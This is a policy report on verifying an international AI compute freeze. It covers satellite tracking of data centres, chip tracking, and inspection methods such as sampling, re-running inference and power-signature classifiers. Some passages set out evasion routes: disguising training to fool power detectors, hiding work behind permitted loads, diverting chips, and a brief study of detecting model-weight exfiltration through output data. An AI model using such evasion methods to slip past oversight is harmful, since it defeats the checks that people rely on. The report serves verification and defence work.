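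Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the public internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text), using updates from at most 20 contributors in each round. Each contributor trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which the software had compressed by a factor of more than 146. The chips were therefore computing 94.5 per cent of the time, but their utilisation could have been lower, because a chip can be busy and still run well below its peak. The finished model scored about as well as Llama 2, a 2023 model of similar size that Meta had trained conventionally on nearly twice as much text.

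Other results are less encouraging. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC (2026)* describes a small model trained across three supercomputers. Communication took only 6 per cent of the time, but the model ended with a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for central training (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). *GeoMesh (2026)* reports that, in tests imitating links between Brazil, South Africa and two European regions, chips stood idle if the sites waited for one another, but the model learned less from the same text if they did not. Google's method avoided most of that loss, but it used faster links.

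The biggest gap in this evidence is the size of the training runs. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1/2,000 as much as the run in the example. Epoch AI thinks decentralised projects can technically reach the frontier but are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. A government that has just received 400,000 H100-equivalents would already have enough.

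Suppose the promised capacity arrives as eight sites with 50,000 H100-equivalents each. Using NVIDIA's figure of about a 4 per cent loss, the run would take 75 days instead of 72. Epoch AI gives a more pessimistic figure for sites that communicate rarely, where going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting the compute by a factor of 1.5. The run would then take 108 days, still far less than 289. A ceiling on each site would therefore achieve little, so the counting rule has to cover all of a state's chips together.

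Splitting a run can even reduce the time lost to chip failures. In Google's simulations, where each chip fails about once a year, a conventional run on 300,000 chips did useful work 80 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a run divided among eight independent groups. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to improve these methods, whatever governments agree. Google's version also combined two generations of its own AI chips in one run, so the frozen chips' age would not prevent their use alongside the new ones.

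### Why megawatts do not fix capacity

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) equates 10 megawatts with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a campus with about 400,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 400 megawatts.

That conversion holds only for one generation of chips. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 performs about 1.4 trillion 16-bit operations per second per watt, and its successor, the B200, performs about 2.25 trillion. If the operators replaced every H100 with B200s and kept to 400 megawatts, the campus would hold roughly 640,000 H100-equivalents and reach 10^27 FLOP in 45 days. The actual gain could differ somewhat because cooling and networking also use electricity.

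Headline speeds overstate the improvement in training speed per watt. NVIDIA says its GB300 systems train up to 1.6 times as fast as the earlier GB200 systems, but it attributes part of this to a higher power ceiling, so the gain per watt must be smaller. Even so, a few modest gains add up over the years it takes to build a campus.

A limit on the number of chips has the same flaw. Limiting total computing speed at a stated numerical precision avoids it, but inspectors then have to check which chips are in the racks.

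### Better algorithms

Better model designs, data and training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that this compute falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Barnett works at MIRI, which wants a halt, but the estimates come from several sources.

At the low end, a year's progress would let the frozen stock match the result of today's 10^27 run in 96 days instead of 289. After three years, when the campus might open, it would need 11 days. At the high end, it would need less than five days after one year. Extrapolating the high-end rate to three years gives about two minutes, which is too implausible to rely on.

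*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes two measures of this progress that matter for a freeze. The reduction in compute needed for a fixed capability determines when a small or hidden stock of chips becomes dangerous. The gain in capability at a fixed amount of compute determines what a state can achieve within the limit. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues expect models trained at their proposed ceiling to keep improving, so they would restrict research as well as training runs.

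The usual estimates of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI (2025)* attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains between 2017 and 2023 to the transformer, a new type of model, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Both save more compute in larger training runs, so much of the apparently steady progress may come from developers' growing budgets. If so, a freeze that kept training runs small might also slow the progress that would otherwise undermine it. This argument relies on extrapolation, and one new idea that works well at small scale would weaken it.

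Barnett points out that models able to do AI research could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone. The campus might therefore weaken the freeze even if it was used only as permitted.

### When the campus undoes the freeze

What matters in the end is how much training the state could finish before others made it stop, the same test that suited the plutonium in North Korea's promised reactors. Rearranging the formula gives the largest stock of chips that would be safe:

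safe number of chips = forbidden FLOP / (peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × response time)

The response time covers noticing the run, agreeing on what it is and acting on it. If that takes 90 days, the safe number for a run of 10^27 FLOP is about 320,000 H100-equivalents. The frozen stock is well below this, but the campus is above it and could finish the run before the response is complete, so the freeze would no longer work. If the response takes 30 days, the safe number is about 960,000. The campus and the frozen stock together could not finish the run in that time, so the freeze would still work.

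The campus's 400,000 H100-equivalents could match today's 10^27 FLOP run in about 10 days, assuming 8-bit training, 50 per cent utilisation and one year of the slowest estimated algorithmic progress. With 30 per cent utilisation and eight poorly connected sites, matching it would take 145 days. A cautious verifier should plan for 10 days, which lowers the safe number of H100-equivalents for a 30-day response to about 130,000.

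A freeze can also hold when a large campus is built if the chips cannot train or the links between them are too slow, though slow links are less of a barrier to reinforcement learning. Retiring old chips in exchange is simpler to check, but in the example, scrapping the entire frozen stock would make room for only a quarter of the campus.

Sometimes the campus makes no difference to the outcome. The frozen stock alone could finish a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and adding the campus would shorten that to 6 days. If the response takes 30 days, it would come too late either way. The freeze would then need a physical obstacle to restarting the old chips, such as removing them. Algorithmic progress eventually creates the same problem, and so does a large enough hidden stock.

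The formula cannot be used to tell how a state intends to use a data centre, because it gives the same result for translating documents as for a secret training run if the chips are the same. It also assumes that the state has the data and staff it needs, and that its training run works the first time.

The formula also cannot supply the response time, which depends on whether anyone notices. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that as the compute needed for a violation shrinks, finding hidden capacity becomes unworkable before tracking new chips or monitoring declared sites does. Ten thousand hidden H100-equivalents would need almost eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP. After three years of algorithmic progress at the slowest estimated rate, the same chips could get the same result in about 107 days.

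## Whether new and hidden data centres can be seen

Outside observers can help verify a staged limit by tracking construction of the promised campus and looking for undeclared data centres. Satellites are much better for tracking known sites than for finding unknown ones.

### Watching a campus go up

A large data centre takes years to build and changes the land around it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists stages that an analyst can follow in satellite images, from site clearing through foundations, steel frame, roof and cooling equipment to commissioning.

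Cleared land shows roughly how big the site could become, and it is visible in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Once the foundations are laid, analysts can sometimes see how the rows of racks will stand before the roof covers them. The power connection gives an early idea of scale. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 megawatts for one substation. A second substation of about the same size suggested another 150 megawatts, which matched the utility's own figures. Cooling equipment is the best visible guide to a site's power, since nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Chip deliveries reveal almost nothing, because a lorry full of AI servers looks like any other lorry.

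Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a site in Inner Mongolia through these stages. Builders started clearing the land in October 2023. The first building was structurally complete by February 2025, and in June the analysts judged that it was running, partly because the image showed coloured fringes around its cooling fans. Spinning fans leave these fringes because satellites record different colours at slightly different moments. In March 2026 another building had its cooling towers, but a crane still stood over it and no vapour was rising. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with an estimated 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents.

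That took nearly three years, so the rival in the example would see a campus like this being built long before it could be used for training. The rival would have much less warning of the last step, filling a finished building with servers. Epoch AI allows three months for this, about as long as the slower of the two response times in the earlier calculation.

Images can also be used to check what builders announce. Khazna, a data-centre company in the United Arab Emirates, said in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site at Ajman, and an image from the day before supports this. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists report acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures".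 In a staged agreement, where one side's obligations may depend on the other's progress, the parties would need to agree on such definitions beforehand.

Aerial photographs showed that xAI had breached its permits in Memphis. The company had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025 the photographs showed 35. After public complaints, it began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. The aerial photographs came from a plane flown over the site specifically to take them. A rival state would need permission for such a flight, but not to photograph the site by satellite.

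### From cooling fans to a number of chips

A finished building does not show how many chips are inside, so analysts have to work it out in steps. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the type and number of cooling units and the size of their fans:

IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each / cooling overhead

number of chips = IT power / power per chip, including its share of the servers and network

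IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.

Estimates based on a data centre's cooling equipment can be very accurate or badly wrong. At a Google building in Omaha, seven cooling towers with two fans each implied 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the figure in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

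For the 400-megawatt campus in the example, that means a range of roughly 290 to 560 megawatts. The safe limit for a 90-day response is 320,000 H100-equivalents, or about 320 megawatts at about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. This is inside the range, so counting fans could not show whether the campus was above or below the limit.

The type of chip also makes it harder to estimate a site's computing capacity from its power. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while SpaceX's Colossus 2 has 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much computing speed from each megawatt as Horinger does. When analysts don't know which chips a site uses, they infer the type from what its owner was buying about three months earlier. That is reasonable for a company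 with nothing to hide, but a state preparing to break a limit might keep its best chips for the campus.

Outsiders also cannot see how full the racks are. The Horinger estimates assume that about 76 per cent of the rack space is in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. If the operators filled the rest, computing speed would rise by nearly a third without any new building. The cost of equipment limits this more than construction does. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion goes on servers and networking. A state could therefore build spare halls fairly cheaply, but filling them would require a large purchase that others could notice.

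Some data centres have too little equipment visible from outside to measure. Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, has no obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power.

Heat images can help show whether a building is running. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because their chips never stop. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, a company that sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50-megawatt hall at the Vineland Data Center campus with a reported start date of October 2025. Drone pictures from March 2026 show all its rooftop cooling in place, but a thermal review found that it was not operating. Finding a hall idle is useful for checking a freeze, but a warm hall could be doing either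 training or inference.

### What a public inventory has found

Epoch AI's inventory is the best public test of how much outsiders can find. Its researchers collect leads from company announcements, news, social media and existing databases, then confirm them with satellite images and building permits. They sometimes find one site while looking for another, as when a search for part of a Meta data centre in Ohio also turned up Amazon and Microsoft sites.

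Koopmanschap and Barten cite an early version of the inventory, which located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. By September 2026, coverage had grown to 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By 3 December it was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. A recent count lists 99 sites, which Epoch AI estimates could together draw 20.4 gigawatts, almost twice New York City's peak demand.

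Most of the missing half is probably just capacity that nobody has catalogued yet. The researchers mostly start with the largest sites and leave out most that opened before 2024. They admit that many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. But the inventory is an easy test for observers, because most of its sites are in the United States, where permits are often online and companies like to publicise their projects. At Horinger, a Chinese local government's announcement helped the analysts, but a government hiding a data centre would not publish one.

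More chips can be traced to an owner than to a location. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the estimates start from chip makers' sales and divide the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and news reports. The owner is often not the user, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies.

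Of the remaining 4.5 million chips, the researchers attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. A million H100s in one place could finish the 10^27 FLOP run from the earlier example in 29 days. It is very unlikely that anyone has gathered that many in one place, but a smaller hidden site would need only a fraction of them.

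### How small a hidden site can be

Smaller data centres stand out less, and more ordinary buildings resemble them. The table covers four sizes and is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis. The last column uses 40 per cent utilisation, as before.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Without concealment | With concealment | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible | 289 days |
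| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable | Could well escape notice | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from other buildings | Harder still | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign | 790 years |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can be recognised by its cooling. The computing equipment fits into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings with up to 18,500 square metres of floor space have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents usually has an air-cooled chiller of the kind used by hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, and its air conditioning resembles the packaged units on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

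Electricity records are also less useful for finding smaller data centres. A data centre's demand for power is high and steady. One estimate is that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw power steadily, and the United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines. Millions of American businesses look similar in these records to a data centre that draws 0.1 megawatts. Investigators also need electricity companies to hand over their records, which a hostile state would not allow.

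The 10-megawatt boundary comes from a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in satellite images. In his test, it found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the total number of sites in the test, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret. They also do not report how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which matters a great deal when searching a whole country. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real boundary could be well below 10.

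Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents rests on this one study. The study shows that detection is possible at that size, but more effort or an intelligence agency's better sensors might find smaller sites. According to the more pessimistic Federation of American Scientists report, analysts searching without a lead might not always be able to pick out even very large data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. Scher and Thiergart say that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres.

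Concealment is the least certain part of the analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Their estimates are judgements, because there is no public record of a government trying to hide a large AI data centre while others tried to find it.

How much a hidden data centre matters depends on the limit. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents could not realistically reach a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, but in 29 days it could reach the 10^24 FLOP ceiling that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose.

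A state could also link several small sites. Twenty hidden sites with 5,000 H100-equivalents each would equal the entire frozen stock in the example, and none would exceed 10 megawatts. But each extra site would raise the risk of discovery. If each had an independent 10 per cent chance of being discovered, inspectors would have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one.

People may therefore be a better source than satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats such images as a supplement and gives more weight to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A small site needs fewer people, so it is harder to find this way too.

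### Following the chips

Inspectors would not have to search for new sites if they knew where every chip went. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a rack in a monitored data centre. It looks feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC dominates production of the chips, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. If tracking failed, governments could halt production, and nobody could currently build a secret factory for the most advanced chips.

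Chip tracking still works for data centres too small for a satellite search to find, but stealing enough chips becomes easier as the number needed for a violation falls. Tracking also starts too late for chips that companies have already sold. Finding those requires a thorough search when the agreement begins, and the records are imprecise for that purpose. An error of 1 per cent in a world total of 20.2 million would be about 200,000 chips.

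Investigators could use customs records to roughly check how many AI chips a government declares. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a database, updated in November 2026, that combines these records with domestic production data to estimate how many AI chips each country has. The estimate would not identify a particular data centre. Chips could also report their own location, but Scher and Thiergart warn that owners might be able to fake it because current chips are probably not secure enough against tampering.

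Smuggling makes chips harder to track. In November 2026 Business Today reported that President Trump had ordered a crackdown on companies suspected of illegally transferring Nvidia's AI chips to China, the third such action he had authorised that year. The repeated crackdowns suggest that smuggling has persisted, but they do not show its scale, and suspicion does not prove that a transfer took place. Epoch AI's ownership estimates leave smuggled chips out of the Chinese total, so China's real share is probably higher. Some of these chips may instead be recorded under their first buyer.

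ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a system to verify customers' real identities, to enforce its existing rules and learn how buyers evade them. An agreement that both governments wanted to keep might work better than these one-sided rules, because China would have promised to help. But the tracking system would not cover any chips smuggled before the agreement began.

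### How the promised campus changes the search

None of these works examines a promised facility, but their findings suggest that it could make hidden capacity either easier or harder to find.

The rival has the advantage of knowing where the campus will be and, if it supplies the chips, of having its own shipping list to show exactly how many it has sent. Inspectors in North Korea, by contrast, had only the government's word for how many graphite blocks it had made for its unfinished reactors. The project would also bring foreign engineers and inspectors into the country, where they might hear about other sites. Analysts could study the finished campus to learn what the country's data centres look like, to help them recognise others. Epoch AI's researchers confirmed an Amazon site in Mississippi by comparing it with one they already knew in Indiana.

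The main danger is that chips for a hidden data centre could arrive among deliveries to the promised campus. Before the campus exists, a state under a freeze has little reason to import AI chips in bulk, so a large shipment would attract attention. While engineers are filling the campus, hundreds of thousands of chips arrive legitimately. Diverting one per cent of 400,000 chips would supply a hidden site with 4,000, enough for 500 servers with eight chips each. At about 130 kilograms a server, they would weigh 65 tonnes and fit on a few lorries. They would draw about 4 megawatts, which is within the gap that Clymer's test left open. Repairs would bring more deliveries for as long as the campus ran, and purchases of chillers and transformers would also look normal.

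Those 4,000 chips alone would need almost 20 years to complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP. After three years of algorithmic progress at the slowest estimated rate, they could train an equally capable model in about nine months.

The campus could help or hurt verification, depending mostly on whether somebody uses serial numbers to match every chip that leaves the factory with one in a rack. That check would reveal that 4,000 chips were missing however well they were hidden, although inspectors would still have to find them. If nobody does it, the campus would make it easier to smuggle chips unnoticed.

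## Whether a data centre's use can be verified

Inspectors who have matched every chip to a rack still have to find out what the chips are doing. In the running example, they have to check that the 100,000 frozen H100-equivalents are off or doing only permitted work, and that the campus's 400,000 run finished models and train nothing. They can check the frozen chips fairly easily if the owner is willing to switch them off. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published encouraging experiments on checking claims like the campus's, but most used a few chips or a simulation.

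### Cutting the power

A data centre with no electricity is the easiest to verify. Inspectors would rely mostly on seals, cameras and regular visits, as they did at North Korea's frozen nuclear plants, and a meter would show any current.

This simple approach is expensive for the owner. At Epoch AI's figure of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, the frozen 100 megawatts represent about $2.6 billion of equipment that earns nothing while it goes out of date. The owner will want to keep the chips running inference, or at least on standby.

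Standby is hard to verify from power draw alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, drew between 63 and 96 watts across several idle states, depending on what it had just been doing. An inspector with only a power meter has to accept anything in that range, so an owner could keep the chip at the low end and use the difference for hidden work. With no declared work, the paper's formula allows up to about a quarter of the chip's capacity to be hidden this way if the hidden work is the least energy-intensive arithmetic the chip can do. If the work is as energy-intensive as running part of a real language model, the limit is about 5 per cent.

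Inspectors could also test whether a chip on standby is really idle. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) proposes sending the chip tasks with a deadline, such as large matrix multiplications or calculations that fill its memory. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. The test doesn't require trusting the chip or its host computer, but the paper presents these tasks as rough indicators, not proof, and some of them use a lot of power.

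Even a simple count of chips requires an institution that can demand it. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA tools and rated itemised hardware inventories as having low feasibility for now, because no international body has the power to demand them.

### Logs and random samples

If the chips stay in use, inspectors need a record of what they did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out a scheme that much of the later work builds on:

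1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and ask the owner to match each fingerprint to a declared run.
4. The two sides repeat parts of that run to check that the transcript really leads to those weights.
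5. Governments track chips from the factory, so that the owner cannot keep some out of the sample.

A fingerprint that matches no declared training run is evidence of a secret one. On an inference campus, each fingerprint should match a finished model, and a series of slightly different fingerprints would suggest training.

Shavit presented this as a design with unsolved problems and warned that many chips already sold lacked the security features it needs. This is still a problem because, according to Monfared and colleagues, even the H100 keeps no sealed log, and someone who controls the host computer can reset or forge a chip's counters.

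Random sampling works because a large training run uses many chips. If a share p of the chips took part and inspectors check n of them,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

To have a 99 per cent chance of picking at least one chip that took part in a training run, inspectors need to sample 44 chips at random if a tenth of the campus's chips took part, 459 if 1 per cent did, and about 4,600 if 0.1 per cent did. The size of the campus hardly affects these numbers.

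Random checks detect a large forbidden run more easily than a small one, because it uses more chips. To reach 10^27 FLOP within a year at 40 per cent utilisation, the state would need about 79,000 chips, a fifth of the campus, and inspectors would probably expose the run by checking 21 chips at random. To reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose, the state would need only 79 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 23,000 for the same chance of exposing the run.

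These numbers hold only if every check gives the right answer. If a check misses half of the non-compliant chips, inspectors need to sample 90 chips instead of 44. If it wrongly flags 3 per cent of compliant chips, a sample of 459 produces about 14 false alarms.

### Running the work again

Inspectors can check inference by repeating some of it. The operator records each request, the model's answer and the settings. Inspectors pick answers at random, rerun those requests on the same model using a computer that both sides trust, and compare the results. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture all traffic entering or leaving the data centre, so that the operator could not leave requests out of the record. A separate cluster would rerun the requests.

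Rerunning a model honestly does not always produce the same answer. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which one model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts, even though it was set to choose the most likely word every time. A cheater could blame any mismatch on this noise, so *DiFR* measures whether an answer differs by more than the noise would explain. In its tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost perfectly from a copy with weights rounded to 4 bits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) concludes that the noise is avoidable. If the operator reports a list of key settings, the verifier can reproduce the output bit for bit, which makes the check pass or fail.

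Repeating a whole calculation to check it can take a lot of computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method in which the operator saves intermediate results between blocks of a model's layers, so that a checker can repeat a single block inside a protected part of a processor.

Researchers have also tested ways to catch operators who hide data in a model's answers, for instance to steal its weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) tested output checks on four open models. For the largest, with 30 billion parameters, the checks slowed the theft at least 200-fold, with a false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a test that inspectors can apply after every answer while keeping the total risk of a false alarm below a fixed level. Some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit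 per token went undetected for at least 250 answers, which is too slow to move a large model but enough to leak a small secret.

Re-running the declared work proves that it took place but not that the chips did nothing else, because a campus could answer every request correctly and still train a model on its spare chips. Inspectors therefore also have to add up the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in the same period, a check Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

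Re-running could help detect reinforcement learning, where a campus might generate attempts for a hidden training run elsewhere. The model generating the attempts has to change as training progresses, so if the agreement allowed only registered models with fixed weights, a bit-for-bit check should expose an altered one. The *DiFR* result is weaker evidence that such changes would be detected, because rounding all the weights to 4 bits probably changes a model much more than a few training updates do.

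### Telling training from inference by its power use

Training follows a regular cycle that inference lacks. In each step, the chips run the model forwards on some examples, work backwards to calculate corrections (gradients), and update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. In a large cluster, the chips then use less power while they exchange gradients, so the whole site's power use rises and falls about once a second.

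Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to pick out training runs using readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. They ran 1,404 jobs, including scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. In each of five rounds, they disguised training in new ways, then retrained the classifier on those disguises. Training spread over several chips was the easiest to catch, at 99.6 per cent or more even for unfamiliar disguises, which is encouraging for a campus. But the method assumes that the operator cannot forge the readings.

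Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that assumption by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cables. The four disguises they used slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe but fitted the detector only to permitted work, so that it would flag anything else and inspectors would not have to foresee every disguise. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter for a whole site.

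| Study | Signal and hardware | Without disguise | With disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own sensors, once a second; nine Nvidia chip types, up to eight chips together | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false alarms | 43–87% caught for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on one H200; 17 language models and 25 other workloads | 97% accuracy | At least 99% caught for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
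| Kimpson | Probe on one H200; one small model | One false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work | At least 99.9% of five-second windows flagged; all 188 hidden episodes caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site meter, at least two readings a second | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | Strongest disguise: as few as 27% of five-minute windows caught, but at least 87% of day-long runs |

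In a 2024 review, Scher and Thiergart thought that classifying a data centre's work by its power use would probably be difficult if a determined state tried to disguise it. These results are better than that suggests, but none comes from a real data centre with an unwilling operator.

If 1 per cent of five-minute windows raise a false alarm, inspectors face about three a day. Combining the readings from a whole day works much better. In the simulation, the result for day-long runs was achieved with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, or about one every three years. However, the site meter detects a regular cycle rather than training itself, so other work with a similar cycle also sets it off.

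Even a successful disguise can make training take longer. The strongest one in the simulation did not slow the chips, but small-scale training with it took 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. If the same increase applied to large models, the state would need 139 to 264 days to match the campus's 72-day run. Both are longer than the 90-day response in the earlier example, so a meter could protect the freeze even if the disguise delayed detection.

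Kimpson's detector has a different weakness. Inspectors have to record examples of the permitted work on the operator's own chips, and the operator could slip some training into the recordings. When training made up about 5 per cent of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the detector completely missed training disguised in one particular way, and it raised no extra alarms that would have warned inspectors of the failure. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and later test the detector by running their own training, some of it disguised. Inspectors also need recordings of every kind of permitted work, which could be a long list at a campus that serves many models.

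### How much could hide behind permitted work

Kimpson and colleagues studied how many extra operations an owner could hide from a power meter on an A100. The energy an operation uses depends on its precision and the numbers involved. An owner can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for other work.

The researchers paired honest and dishonest runs that used the same total energy. The most successful dishonest run included hidden operations equal to 41 per cent of the chip's peak 16-bit capacity. That is about as many operations as a chip performs when training at 40 per cent utilisation, though the hidden work here was simple 8-bit arithmetic. They put the theoretical limit at 116 per cent, which exceeds 100 per cent because the chip performs 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones.

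The limit falls to 5.9 per cent if inspectors re-run the declared work to measure its energy use, can see the chip's clock speed, and can assume that the hidden work uses as much energy per operation as a real language model. This figure also depends on an assumption about the chip's idle power. If the limit applied across the campus, a hidden run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 490 days.

That would be slow enough, but the conditions are hard to meet. No method now in use lets outsiders read the clock reliably, and without such a reading, re-running is hardly better than the meter alone. Kimpson and colleagues also do not extend the formula to a whole data centre, where an operator could choose how to divide the work among chips.

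### Limiting the links between chips

Inspectors would have less to interpret if the campus could not train efficiently. To achieve this, Scher and Thiergart propose fast links inside groups of 128 chips and slow links outside them. They think builders could do this with small changes to existing technology, provided that inspectors have physical access. Nobody would have to look at the operator's code. The proposal is a design, and how well it works depends on where the limit is set.

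If each of the 128 chips produces 2,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes per token, the group needs to send out about 1 megabyte of text a second. A full set of gradients for a 72-billion-parameter model, at 2 bytes each, is 144 gigabytes, so sending it once at that rate would take about 39 hours. Conventional training would be hopelessly slow, because it needs to exchange gradients at every step.

A small change to the limit would weaken it considerably. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that a common format adds about 200 bytes of packaging to every token. If the limit allowed for those extra bytes, the gradients would get through in 46 minutes instead of 39 hours. Even without that change, the 146-fold compression that Lidin and colleagues used would cut the 39 hours to about 16 minutes, less than the 20 minutes for which their contributors trained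 between exchanges. A group would also have to receive everyone else's updates, which would take longer. The limit would still slow this kind of training but might not stop it.

The limit should cover incoming traffic too. A campus that generates attempts for a training run elsewhere sends out only text, but it must receive updated weights every few training updates. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the weights take up 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and would take about 17 hours to transfer over the same slow link. The operator would need a supervised way to install new models, since a campus that could never update its models would soon lose its customers.

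### Hardware that enforces the rules

A more ambitious idea is to build the rules into the equipment. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in or out. This processor could check the chip's work against the agreed rules and sign a statement that the chip had complied. According to Scher and Thiergart, it could also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the device would erase the secret keys used to sign statements, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing tiny fuses.

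*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that manufacturers have protected cryptographic processors with secure enclosures for decades. AI chips need enclosures of a different shape that can also remove a lot of heat. A cheaper enclosure might reveal tampering without preventing it, which is enough if inspectors visit often.

Enforcement has an important advantage over detection because hardware that blocks a forbidden run does so without waiting for governments to agree on a response. How quickly the campus could finish the run would then matter less. But a state would be reluctant to depend on a campus that its rival might be able to switch off. The designers of the enclosure want its self-destruct mechanism to work without any remote trigger. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

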